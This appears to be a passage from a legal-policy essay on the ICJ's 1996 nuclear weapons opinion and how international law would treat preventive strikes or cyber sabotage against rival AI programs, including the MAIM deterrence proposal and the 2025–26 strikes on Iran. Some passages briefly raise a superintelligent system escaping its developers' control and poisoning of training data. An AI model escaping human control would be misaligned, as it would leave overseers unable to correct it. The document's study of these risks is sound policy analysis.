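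Guillaume mostly agreed with Schwebel about the law, but voted no because the Court had not openly recognised deterrence as lawful. Rosalyn Higgins, the British judge, objected that the Court had not given an answer. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins* (1996), she pointed out that the clause left open whether a state fighting for survival could break humanitarian law, a right the nuclear states had never claimed. The seventh no vote came from Oda, who had opposed answering the request at all.

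More judges agreed that using nuclear weapons is normally illegal than the tied vote suggests. Shahabuddeen and Koroma objected only to the word "generally" in that finding, and even Schwebel called the finding "not unreasonable". The judges did not simply follow their governments either, since the Chinese and Russian judges voted for the paragraph.

The judges who supported the paragraph also disagreed about what it meant. Mohammed Bedjaoui, the Algerian president who broke the tie, insisted in a declaration published by the International Court of Justice (1996) that the Court was not leaving "the door ajar" to legality. Raymond Ranjeva, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Ranjeva* (1996), thought the paragraph confirmed that nuclear weapons were illegal, but worried that the survival clause might blur the rule. Guillaume concluded the opposite, reasoning that if the law gives no guidance in an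 extreme case, states remain free to act.

Guillaume's reading goes too far. The Court attributed its uncertainty to both the state of the law and the facts available to it, and a lack of facts does not show that the law has no rule. Under the unanimous findings, a government must also show that it is acting in self-defence before it can rely on the clause, so saying that its survival is in danger is not enough. But Guillaume's argument is respectable, which is all that a government needs if it wants to keep its options open.

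### The duty to disarm

The Assembly had not asked about disarmament, and Guillaume worried that the Court was going beyond the question. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. The Court held that they must also bring those negotiations to a conclusion, so taking part in talks is not enough.

The fact sheet *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, from the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, treats the duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament as binding on every state that has nuclear weapons. The opinion is less clear, because the judges said the duty "formally" concerned the 182 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not include India, Israel or Pakistan, though they added that disarmament needed the cooperation of all states. They also set no deadline, so each nuclear power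 can say it is willing to negotiate but the others are not.

### Thirty years of follow-up resolutions

In December 1996 the General Assembly voted 115 to 22, with 32 abstentions, to welcome the opinion and call for negotiations to begin the next year on a convention banning nuclear weapons. Those negotiations did not begin, and the Assembly has adopted a similar resolution every year since.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/33 on 1 December 2025 and asked all states to report what they had done to carry it out. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2026) told governments that budget constraints limited the resulting report to 5,386 words, including everything the states submitted. If all 193 members replied, each would have fewer than 28 words, though the office also publishes full replies online. The resolutions keep drawing attention to the court's unanimous finding on disarmament,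 but a yearly request for information puts little pressure on a nuclear power.

### The Marshall Islands cases

The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, sought a binding judgment on the duty to negotiate. In April 2014 it filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states, arguing that they had failed to negotiate disarmament and that customary law required even those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty to do so.

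Most of the Marshall Islands' cases failed at once for lack of consent, because only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance and none of the other six states agreed to appear. On 5 October 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The Marshall Islands had criticised the nuclear powers at international conferences, but the majority thought its statements were too general for each respondent to know that the Marshall Islands was accusing it of a breach.

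The votes were nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases and eight to eight in the British one, which the Court's president decided with a casting vote. Bedjaoui, whom the Marshall Islands had appointed as an extra judge, was among the dissenters. The critics had a good point, since Britain's arguments in court showed that the two governments disagreed. A claimant could avoid this problem by sending a formal protest first. But Britain narrowed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction a few months after the judgment, so the Marshall Islands could not simply send a protest and sue again.

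The ICJ never decided whether any state had breached the duty it had announced unanimously 20 years earlier. The advisory opinion had given a small state a strong legal argument, but that state had no court in which it could use the argument against the largest nuclear powers.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The Court's finding that no complete ban existed gave campaigners a new aim. From 2014, Austria and its allies called on states to "fill the legal gap". On 7 July 2017, a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. The treaty, which came into force in January 2021, bans possessing nuclear weapons as well as using or threatening to use them.

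The preamble to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons repeats the opinion's duty to negotiate almost word for word, but it drops the qualifications that had disappointed the drafters. It says that "any use" of nuclear weapons would violate humanitarian law, without the word "generally" or the clause about survival. The treaty owed more to a series of conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war than to the opinion, but the opinion gave the drafters legal language that no government could dismiss as invented by campaigners.

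By late 2025 the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 74 parties, and none of them had nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States said on the day of its adoption that they did not intend ever to join. Because a treaty binds only the states that accept it, the nuclear powers can still rely on the answer the Court gave in 1996.

### Nuclear doctrine and arsenals

Some nuclear powers now describe their policy in terms close to the Court's. Britain says it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defence of its NATO allies. The American policy reviews of 2010 and 2022 also referred to "extreme circumstances", but they included defending the "vital interests" of the United States and its allies, a looser standard than the Court's reference to national survival. In 2013 the United States said its nuclear plans must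 respect the rules protecting civilians.

The opinion probably deserves little credit for this. The United States had already told the Court in 1995 that the law of armed conflict governed nuclear weapons. The survival clause also suited governments that wanted to present an existing policy as lawful. Such wording can easily change. From 2010, Russia's doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the existence of the state was in danger, but in November 2024 Russia lowered the threshold to a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity.

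The number of nuclear warheads fell from more than 40,000 in 1996, according to an estimate Koroma cited, to about 12,240 in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Most of the reduction came from the United States and Russia dismantling Cold War stockpiles, which they had begun doing before the Assembly asked its question. Neither government has suggested that it was carrying out the Court's opinion.

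The trend has since become less encouraging. The same institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in January 2025, more than twice as many as a decade earlier. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021. About 2,100 warheads, nearly all American or Russian, were on missiles ready to launch at short notice, and almost every nuclear-armed state was modernising its forces. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

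## What the Court could say about preventive strikes on AI programs

In 1996 the judges considered nuclear weapons, which states had possessed for half a century. A request about preventive strikes on AI programs would concern a capability that no state is known to have, and the force a rival might use to stop a state from acquiring it. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to ask the Court about AI. But strategists have discussed such strikes openly since 2025, and Israel and the United States have twice bombed Iran over what its nuclear program might become, so much of the legal argument already exists.

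### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of the idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, because a state that had it alone might develop weapons that cancelled out other countries' nuclear deterrents. Rivals would therefore threaten to wreck the project before it succeeded, and fear of this would discourage states from racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

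A state would start with espionage. It could then turn to covert sabotage, using insiders to tamper with training data or hackers to degrade a training run. If that failed, it could attack data centres openly and, in dire circumstances, threaten targets unrelated to AI. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic weapons, and burying one could raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

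Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) wrote in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence, which amounts to a legal claim. They compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Their main trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

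They were answering several critics. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, had called the threats unilateral and coercive, and pointed out that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is destroyed, so the threat may not deter. David Abecassis thought a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, questioned the parallel with nuclear deterrence, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a state under threat of sabotage could still build an AI system that escapes its control.

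Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates about a 25 per cent chance that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) delays AI development by at least six months, taking China as the state that attacks and the United States as the one that races. The estimate multiplies three probabilities: 70 per cent that China would expect American superintelligence to end its standing as a great power, 60 per cent that China would act if it did expect this, and 60 per cent that the United States would then back down. The figures are personal guesses, but they show that the delay depends on several steps going right.

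Several critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with vague ones. Even if that is true, vague red lines would be a poor defence in court, because a government that had bombed a data centre would have to tell the judges what attack it was preventing and when it had expected that attack.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. A missile strike on a data centre is a use of force whether a government or a company owns the building. To be lawful, the strike needs the host state's consent, Security Council authorisation, or a valid claim of self-defence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and requires a state that uses it to report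 to the Council immediately.

On a strict reading of "occurs", the attack must already have begun. Supporters of anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an imminent attack, say the word "inherent" preserved an older customary right. They trace it to 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

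A preventive strike, against a threat that may mature later, cannot pass that test. *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, a page by the law firm ARROWS, makes the usual distinction between force against an imminent attack, which states have come to accept, and preventive war, which has no valid basis in the Charter. The first claim is overstated, because many governments still reject anticipatory self-defence altogether, but there is much more agreement on the second. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the raid.

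Suppose a government learns that a rival will finish training a superintelligent model in three months. An attack may still not be imminent, because the rival would have to decide to use the model against others, develop weapons with it and deploy them. Webster's test depends on how close the attack is rather than how close the capability is, so most strikes on an unfinished model would be preventive. The answer might change if the rival had already decided to attack as soon as training ended, and the government striking the model could prove it.

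States could try to settle the matter by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would expressly allow "Protective Actions" against a state building superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. States that joined might consent to some enforcement on their own territory, but they could not waive the rights of a state that did not join. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations also prevail over their obligations under other treaties. A strike on a state outside the treaty would still need the Security Council's approval or a valid claim of self-defence.

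### What the Court has decided about self-defence

The Court has never ruled on whether a state may strike first against an imminent attack. It expressed no view on the question in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, because Nicaragua and the United States had argued only about attacks that had already happened.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the Court held that sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack if the violence is serious enough, but that supplying rebels with weapons is not. It also held that a state may use force on behalf of another only if the other has suffered an armed attack, says so and asks for help. A country with no AI program of its own could therefore not lawfully invite an ally to bomb a third country's data centre merely because it feared the research there.

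The United States had explained some past interventions by citing the other country's ideology or level of armaments. The judges treated these explanations as statements of policy, which could not create a legal right. But they added that a new exception might change customary law if other states accepted it in principle. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to shift in favour of disrupting AI projects. For the law to shift too, a government would have to claim the right openly and persuade other states to agree. Covert sabotage cannot change the law this way, because a state that hides its actions is not claiming a right to take them.

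In 2003 the Court looked more closely at proof. A missile had hit a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag in October 1987, and a mine had damaged an American warship the following April. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed several Iranian oil platforms in response. According to the ICJ's *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States had to prove that:

- Iran was responsible for attacks on the United States;
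- those attacks were serious enough to count as armed attacks;
- the response was necessary and proportionate;
- the platforms were a legitimate military target.

In Oil Platforms (2003), the ICJ found insufficient evidence that Iran had fired the missile the United States was responding to, so the American self-defence claim failed. It also found too little evidence of military activity on the platforms. This precedent would make it harder to justify a strike on a commercial data centre, which also looks civilian from outside and may be doing military work. The attacker would have to show what was running on the servers, and might have to reveal how it knew.

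The wall opinion raises a different difficulty, because one reason the judges gave for dismissing Israel's claim of self-defence was that Israel had not attributed the attacks to a foreign state. Much of the fear about superintelligence is that a company will lose control of it without any government intending harm. If a runaway system did damage abroad, the victim might struggle to identify a state that had attacked it. Some judges criticised this part of the wall opinion, and a year later the Court left open whether a state can defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

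The ICJ's judgment in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005) comes nearest to the problem of preventive strikes. Ugandan forces had fought in Congo from August 1998 to June 2003, and Uganda said it was defending itself. The judges again took no position on imminent attacks. But they noted that the aims in Uganda's own military document were "essentially preventative", and held that Article 51 does not allow force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond its strict terms. The Court found that Uganda had violated the ban on force and owed reparations (McGuinness, *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, 2006).

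The judges said that a worried state has other means, above all the Security Council. The Council is little help if the program belongs to the United States or China, since either could veto any action. Supporters of MAIM can fairly object that the law offers them a remedy their rival can block. But the Charter does not give states a right to act alone whenever the Council is deadlocked. If it did, the same reasoning would allow attacks on every permanent member.

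### Necessity, countermeasures and cyber sabotage

A state that cannot claim self-defence might plead necessity, arguing that the law should excuse its strike because the harm from AI could be enormous. This plea failed for Israel in 2004. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility rule it out for any act that violates a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression. Some lawyers argue that a small strike falls short of aggression and so might still qualify. Even then, the attacker would have to show that the peril was imminent and that it had no other way to stop it, which raises the same problems of timing and evidence.

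Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility do not allow them to include the threat or use of force. They also require a prior breach. No general treaty limits how powerful an AI model a state may train, so a rival could not easily treat the training itself as a breach.

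Cyber operations are easier to justify legally than physical strikes. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data China uses to train AI. They thought China's AI development was "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack, which would rule out a claim of self-defence. But they also thought that poisoning the data would probably not amount to force, so the United States would not need to claim self-defence.

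A second rule still forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other state is free to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen say that the intended result matters most, and that sabotage is more likely to be coercive if its purpose is to dictate what China does. A secret operation that only slows a training run might stay within the law. But MAIM depends on telling rivals that sabotage will continue until they give up, and the more clearly a government communicates that threat, the more its sabotage looks like coercion.

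| Action against a rival's AI program in peacetime | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Stealing plans or model files | No general ban on espionage in international law |
| Quietly corrupting training data | Probably not force, but unlawful if coercive |
| Hacking a cooling system so that servers burn | Probably force, because of the physical damage |
| Arming and training a group to blow up a data centre | Force, on the reasoning in the Nicaragua case |
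| Threatening a missile strike | Unlawful if the strike would be |
| Carrying out a missile strike | Force, and probably an armed attack that lets the victim defend itself |

The middle of the table is the least certain. The National (2026) still described state-sponsored cyber warfare as a legal grey area, in which it is unclear when a network attack counts as force. Many lawyers think Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, did count, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so. The Court has never decided the point, and a question about missiles would let it avoid doing so.

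A state can threaten force without words, but the Court requires more than a show of strength. In 1986 it did not accept that American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's border amounted to a threat of force in the circumstances. The Court might likewise not condemn a state for moving bombers within range of a rival's data centres, but it probably would condemn a public warning that a particular training run will be met with a missile strike.

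### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later by attacking three nuclear sites. On 28 February 2026 the two countries launched a much larger operation, in which they killed Iran's head of state. The Security Council held an emergency meeting the same day, according to LCNP's *Military strikes conducted by the United States and Israel*. These strikes are the most recent examples of great-power force against a technology that the attackers said they could not let a rival complete.

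Daniel Meron, Israel's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, defended the June operation in JUSTICE. He argued that it was a new phase of an ongoing war, since Iran had attacked Israel directly in April and October 2024 and supported armed groups that were still attacking it. He also said the last opportunity to stop an Iranian bomb would soon pass. He called the threat existential, citing Iran's declared wish to eliminate Israel and the International Atomic Energy Agency's finding on 12 June that Iran had breached its non-proliferation obligations.

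The argument about an existing war is the most familiar to lawyers because it relies on past attacks, but its weakness is timing. Force in self-defence must be necessary. In the Nicaragua case, the judges found the American measures unnecessary because they began months after El Salvador's government had repulsed the main rebel offensive. Iran's last direct attack on Israel came eight months before Israel's strikes in June 2025. Israel had a better case based on the armed groups' attacks if it could show that Iran was substantially involved in them, since supplying weapons alone is not enough.

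The "last opportunity" argument has academic support. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records that most of its experts accepted that a state may act in its last feasible window before an attack. The other side must still be committed to launching an attack, and Israel's critics reply that building a weapon does not prove a decision to use it.

The American law professor John Yoo went further in 2004, arguing that governments should weigh the probability and size of the harm along with its timing. His theory would support a strike on superintelligence better than any other theory, because even a small chance of human extinction is an enormous expected harm. The same reasoning is its main defect, since a large enough feared harm would justify a strike at almost any probability, and each AI power could use the theory against all the others.

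The Institute of International Law's *Declaration on the Military Operation against Iran* (2026) rejected the attackers' case on 31 March. The Institute, an old and influential association of international lawyers, acknowledged the argument about Iran's nuclear program but restated its 2007 position that preventive self-defence has "no basis in international law" without an actual or "manifestly imminent" attack. Against any lesser threat, only the Security Council may authorise force. The declaration has no legal force of its own and does not answer Meron's claim that a war was already under way. But it carries weight on preventive strikes, the issue that matters most for AI, because the Institute rules them out even though it accepts force against a manifestly imminent attack.

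The strikes have probably not changed the law yet. Israel's ambassador relied mainly on familiar ideas such as an ongoing conflict and last resort, and the United States told the Security Council in June 2025 that it was acting in collective self-defence. Neither government plainly claimed a new right to destroy dangerous technology. Similarly, the Court noted in 1986 that the United States had justified its actions in Nicaragua only under what the Court called the "classic" rules.

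A government that struck an AI program would have fewer grounds to cite than Israel had when it struck Iran. Iran had accepted treaty limits on its nuclear work, and an international agency had found it in breach. No comparable agency inspects AI laboratories. The United States and China have also not been exchanging missiles, so neither could present an attack as part of an existing war.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres

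On 1 March 2026, the day after the second campaign began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, though perhaps by a drone aimed at something nearby, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented deliberate targeting of commercial data centres in a military operation.

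These attacks are a poor precedent for MAIM because Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Its state television said the aim was to identify how the centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The legal debate has mainly been about targeting, meaning what a state may attack once a war is under way. Separate rules govern whether a state may use force at all, and a government that strikes a data centre in peacetime has to satisfy both sets.

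Under the law of targeting, a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security explains that a centre running military AI or processing battlefield intelligence would qualify. A centre does not qualify merely because a company once trained a model there that the army later used. An attacker in doubt should treat the building as civilian and cannot strike it to resolve the doubt. No public evidence shows that American forces were using the Gulf centres.

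Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military target. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that an attacker must also count the damage to the civilian servers inside and avoid the attack if that harm would be excessive. Counting that damage can make a large difference. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) gives the example of an accidental peacetime fire at one data centre in Strasbourg in 2021, which took down more than 3.6 million web pages.

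These rules would make some MAIM strikes unlawful even during a war. A laboratory training a general-purpose model for future release may contribute nothing to the fighting. An attacker would need good evidence that the armed forces were going to use the model. UNIDIR adds that armies can rely on computers in neutral countries, so a state trying to cut off its enemy's computing power might be drawn into attacking those countries.

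### A general question about preventive strikes

A sponsor wanting the broadest support could ask:

> May a state use or threaten force against artificial intelligence facilities in another state when no armed attack from that state has begun or is imminent?

The consent objection would be weak because the question names no state. The AI powers would more likely repeat the 1996 objection that the question is abstract, which the judges rejected. If the Assembly adopted the request just after a threat or a strike, the state responsible might say that the request concealed a dispute. The judges could reply that the use of force is central to the UN's work, as they did in the wall case.

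The Court would probably say that a preventive strike on an AI program is unlawful unless the Security Council has authorised it. A large majority of judges could agree on this, because they would not have to settle whether anticipatory self-defence is lawful. They would probably say the same about threats to carry out such a strike.

The narrow question that makes that agreement possible would also limit the opinion's usefulness, as Serbia's question about Kosovo did. It covers only strikes against threats that are not imminent, and any attacker would claim that the threat was imminent because superintelligence was weeks away. The sponsor could prevent this by also asking what makes a threat from AI imminent, but that would raise the issue the Court avoided in 1986 and 2005. The judges might divide badly or decline to answer.

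An AI power would also cite the survival paragraph of the 1996 opinion, but that paragraph covers only a state already acting in self-defence. The wording above keeps the risk of the Court leaving another such gap fairly low. Adding "in any circumstance", as the General Assembly did in 1994, would raise that risk sharply.

### A question about a named strike

After an attack, the victim's allies might prefer something more pointed:

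> What are the legal consequences of State A's missile attack on a data centre in State B, for the states concerned and for all other states?

State A could seriously object that it had not consented to the Court deciding the dispute. An advisory opinion would decide most of what State B could have sued over if both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Judges who shared Joan Donoghue's view of the Chagos request would find this hard to accept. The majority would probably still answer the request, since an attack by one state on another is plainly a matter of international peace. Some judges might want to leave the question to the Security Council, as several did over Kosovo, particularly if the Council was still discussing the attack.

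Evidence would be a bigger problem. State A would say that its intelligence showed what the model could do, but it could not reveal its sources. State B would also have reasons to keep its technology secret. In a lawsuit, State A would have to prove the armed attack it was responding to, as the United States had to in the *Oil Platforms* case. No state has that burden in advisory proceedings, and Judge Buergenthal's objection to the wall opinion would be stronger here because the disputed facts would be highly technical.

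If State A relied only on what the model might do one day, the judges would probably find the strike unlawful and say that State A owed reparation. They could also tell other states not to assist further strikes, for example by lending airbases. Third-state duties would matter less here than for an occupation, because a missile strike is over in minutes and may leave no continuing situation for others to recognise or maintain.

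This wording carries the greatest risk of an answer that leaves open whether a state may strike when its survival is at stake. State A would insist that it had prevented its own destruction, relying on secret evidence the judges could not test. The easiest course for the judges would be to say that the facts did not allow a definite conclusion, which State A would present as an acquittal. If State B would let inspectors in, sponsors could reduce this risk by waiting for an independent inquiry and putting its findings in the dossier.

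### A question about dangerous AI itself

The third draft asks about the danger that the strikes are meant to prevent. Its first part borrows its form from the United Nations text of the climate request:

> (a) What are the obligations of states to ensure that the development of artificial intelligence under their jurisdiction or control does not cause catastrophic harm to other states or to human life? (b) What are the legal consequences of a breach, and what measures may other states lawfully take in response?

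States would have little basis for objecting to this question on grounds of consent, because it applies to all of them and contains no accusation against any. A government might say that AI policy is its own business, but that is an argument about what the Court's answer should be.

The Court could draw on existing law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It bases this duty on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. The climate opinion makes it easier to imagine the Court accepting this argument. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) stresses the opinion's standard of due diligence, which would also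 suit AI. Private firms develop much of the technology, but the duty would again fall on governments, since the climate opinion created no direct obligations for businesses (Chatham House, *The ICJ’s climate ruling*, 2025).

The analogy to the climate case has limits, because the judges there could rely on three treaties and decades of agreed science. Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists do not agree on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that the law on military force concentrates on starting and fighting wars and neglects how states develop technology in peacetime. The Court would therefore probably say only that states must assess serious risks, regulate the companies under their control and cooperate with other governments. It would be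 unlikely to forbid superintelligence or limit the size of models.

The drafting could go wrong in part (b). If the judges found that reckless AI development breaches a legal duty, an injured state would have a breach to respond to, which Corn and Jensen thought it would usually lack. It might then defend cyber sabotage below the threshold of force as a countermeasure. Some sponsors might welcome this as a safer alternative to missiles, but others would be alarmed that they had given states a legal argument for hacking.

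The survival problem is smaller here because the question does not ask about force. Unless the question explicitly excludes force, though, a state could still claim that its rival's breach threatened its existence and that ordinary countermeasures were too weak. The sponsor should therefore write "measures not involving the threat or use of force" into part (b). The judges would then not have to consider whether a breach could ever justify an attack, but their opinion would not directly address strikes. A sponsor that wanted both answers would have to add the first question and accept a harder fight over the wording.

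## Whether an opinion on AI strikes would change what states do

The Court would probably call a preventive strike on an AI program unlawful. Most international lawyers already consider preventive force unlawful, and that did not stop the United States and Israel from attacking Iran in 2026. An opinion would change what states do only if it influenced governments that are undecided or whose help an attacker needs. The General Assembly would also have to request the opinion early enough for the Court to deliver it before the strike.

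### The Assembly's silence on Iran

On 2 March 2026, two days after the attack on Iran began, the Washington nonprofit DAWN sent a letter to governments' UN missions, *Emergency Special Session on the US-Israeli War Against Iran* (2026). DAWN urged them to call an emergency session and declare the attack a war of aggression, pointing out that 141 states had condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in such a session in 2022.

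The Assembly's 80th session ended in September 2026 without a resolution of that kind. In a survey of the session, Gaston lists two resolutions on Ukraine but none on the legality of the attack on Iran. The Assembly now debates every Security Council veto, but its debate in April followed the Chinese and Russian veto of a draft resolution on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The Assembly's president encouraged members to propose draft resolutions for the whole region. Gaston suggests that the Assembly was partly responsible for the "missed opportunity" because it adopted nothing afterwards.

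Iran's conduct is probably the main reason. It answered the attack by firing at American bases, but also at airports, hotels and ports in Gulf states. The African Union and the Arab League joined in condemnation that Just Security describes as near-universal. The Gulf states took their complaint to the Security Council, which on 11 March demanded that Iran stop. China and Russia abstained, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). Several of the Arab governments that had sponsored the Assembly's requests about Israel were under Iranian fire in March 2026.

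Many governments also did not want to quarrel with Washington. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) noted in the first week that few states would publicly call the attack unlawful, and that some had endorsed it. A conditional ceasefire from April, with Pakistan mediating, gave cautious governments another reason to wait.

A victim with more diplomatic support than Iran might get a different response. But a sponsor can't rely on an attack to produce the votes for a request, because governments will judge the victim as well as the attacker. Asking before anyone has struck would be safer because no government would have to take a side in a war, though it would be harder to persuade members that the question is urgent.

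### Votes on military AI

The Assembly's votes on military AI give a rough idea of who might support a request for an opinion. In December 2024 it adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to two, with five abstentions. That resolution was mild, affirming that international law applies and asking for governments' views. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a draft resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. Nuclear-armed states led the opposition.

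The 1994 request on nuclear weapons, which won only 78 votes, is the better guide, because a request about strikes would also affect the military plans of great powers. A general question about preventive strikes on AI facilities might win 85 to 115 votes, with perhaps 10 to 30 against, though this is a guess. That result would be enough for a majority and probably for two-thirds of those voting yes or no.

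The Non-Aligned Movement, whose members have long rejected preventive force, would be the natural sponsor. The United States would probably oppose the request. China is harder to predict because an opinion against strikes would help protect its own laboratories but would also restrict it if an American company were the first to approach superintelligence.

### How far AI would move before an answer

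Of the requests described earlier, the one on Israel's wall took the least time, about seven months, and the one on climate took the most, about 28. AI systems change a great deal in either period. The evaluation group METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach about 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

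| | Seven-month wait | 28-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings | 7 ÷ 3.6 = 1.9 | 28 ÷ 3.6 = 7.8 |
| Growth in the time horizon | About 4 times | About 220 times |
| A 27-hour horizon becomes | About 100 hours | About 5,900 hours |

The last figure is roughly three years of full-time work. It assumes that the trend continues for more than two years, which is not guaranteed, and small errors in the doubling time compound over that period. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. If doubling took 10 per cent longer, the horizon would grow about 130 times over 28 months, and if it took 10 per cent less, about 400 times. The horizons are less certain than the doubling time. They also come largely from software tasks, so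 they do not measure how dangerous a model is or how close anyone is to superintelligence.

An opinion that relied on current AI models would be out of date by the time the judges delivered it. The sponsor of the request should ask only about the legal rule, because whether a state may bomb a rival that has not decided to attack does not depend on how long a task the rival's AI can complete.

A request could also have some effect before the Court answers. In the Wall case, hearings opened 11 weeks after the Assembly's vote. An AI power that took part would have to say in public whether it claimed a right to strike first, and other governments could later quote its answer back to it. If it stayed away, its allies would still have to decide what to file. But if the Assembly waited until AI systems were designing their successors, its request would probably come too late to have these effects.

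### British bases in the Iran war

The best recent evidence on whether law restrains an ally comes from Britain. The United States must ask permission before it mounts operations from British bases, according to Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran*. In February 2026 it wanted to use two of them, RAF Fairford in western England and Diego Garcia, for a campaign against Iran.

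Britain refused to let the United States use its bases to strike Iran. Padgett's *UK refuses to let Trump use RAF bases to strike Iran* cites a report in *The Times* that the government feared breaching international law, and that Trump had responded by attacking the Chagos deal. The fullest account of the decision is The Spectator's *‘Whose side are you on?’* (2026), which draws on unnamed ministers, aides and security officials. American officials first asked about the bases on 11 February. By then the attorney general, Richard Hermer, had concluded that Britain could not lawfully support a pre-emptive strike unless Iran posed an imminent threat to Britain. A senior government source told the magazine that almost everyone agreed.

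Senior ministers met on 27 February, the day before the attack, and were divided. The Spectator reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, saw a case for lending the bases, but that the energy secretary, the chancellor and the foreign secretary blocked it. Starmer later denied that there had been a "specific decision to be made" at that meeting. According to the radio station Mansfield 103, the government did not deny the story. *UK investigates leak of information from meeting about U.S. base request* (Young and Demony, 2026) reported that the government had opened an inquiry into the leak. The inquiry and the lack of a denial suggest that the leak was genuine, though not that every detail was right.

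The attack went ahead without the British bases. That Saturday the Americans made a narrower request, to use the bases against Iran's missile sites. In a televised address (*PM statement on Iran*) on 1 March, Starmer (2026) agreed to the request for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", to destroy the missiles before Iran could fire them at its neighbours. The UK Government (2026) published a summary of the legal reasoning the same day. The summary relied on the collective self-defence of Gulf states that had asked for help, and did not address whether the original American and Israeli strikes were lawful.

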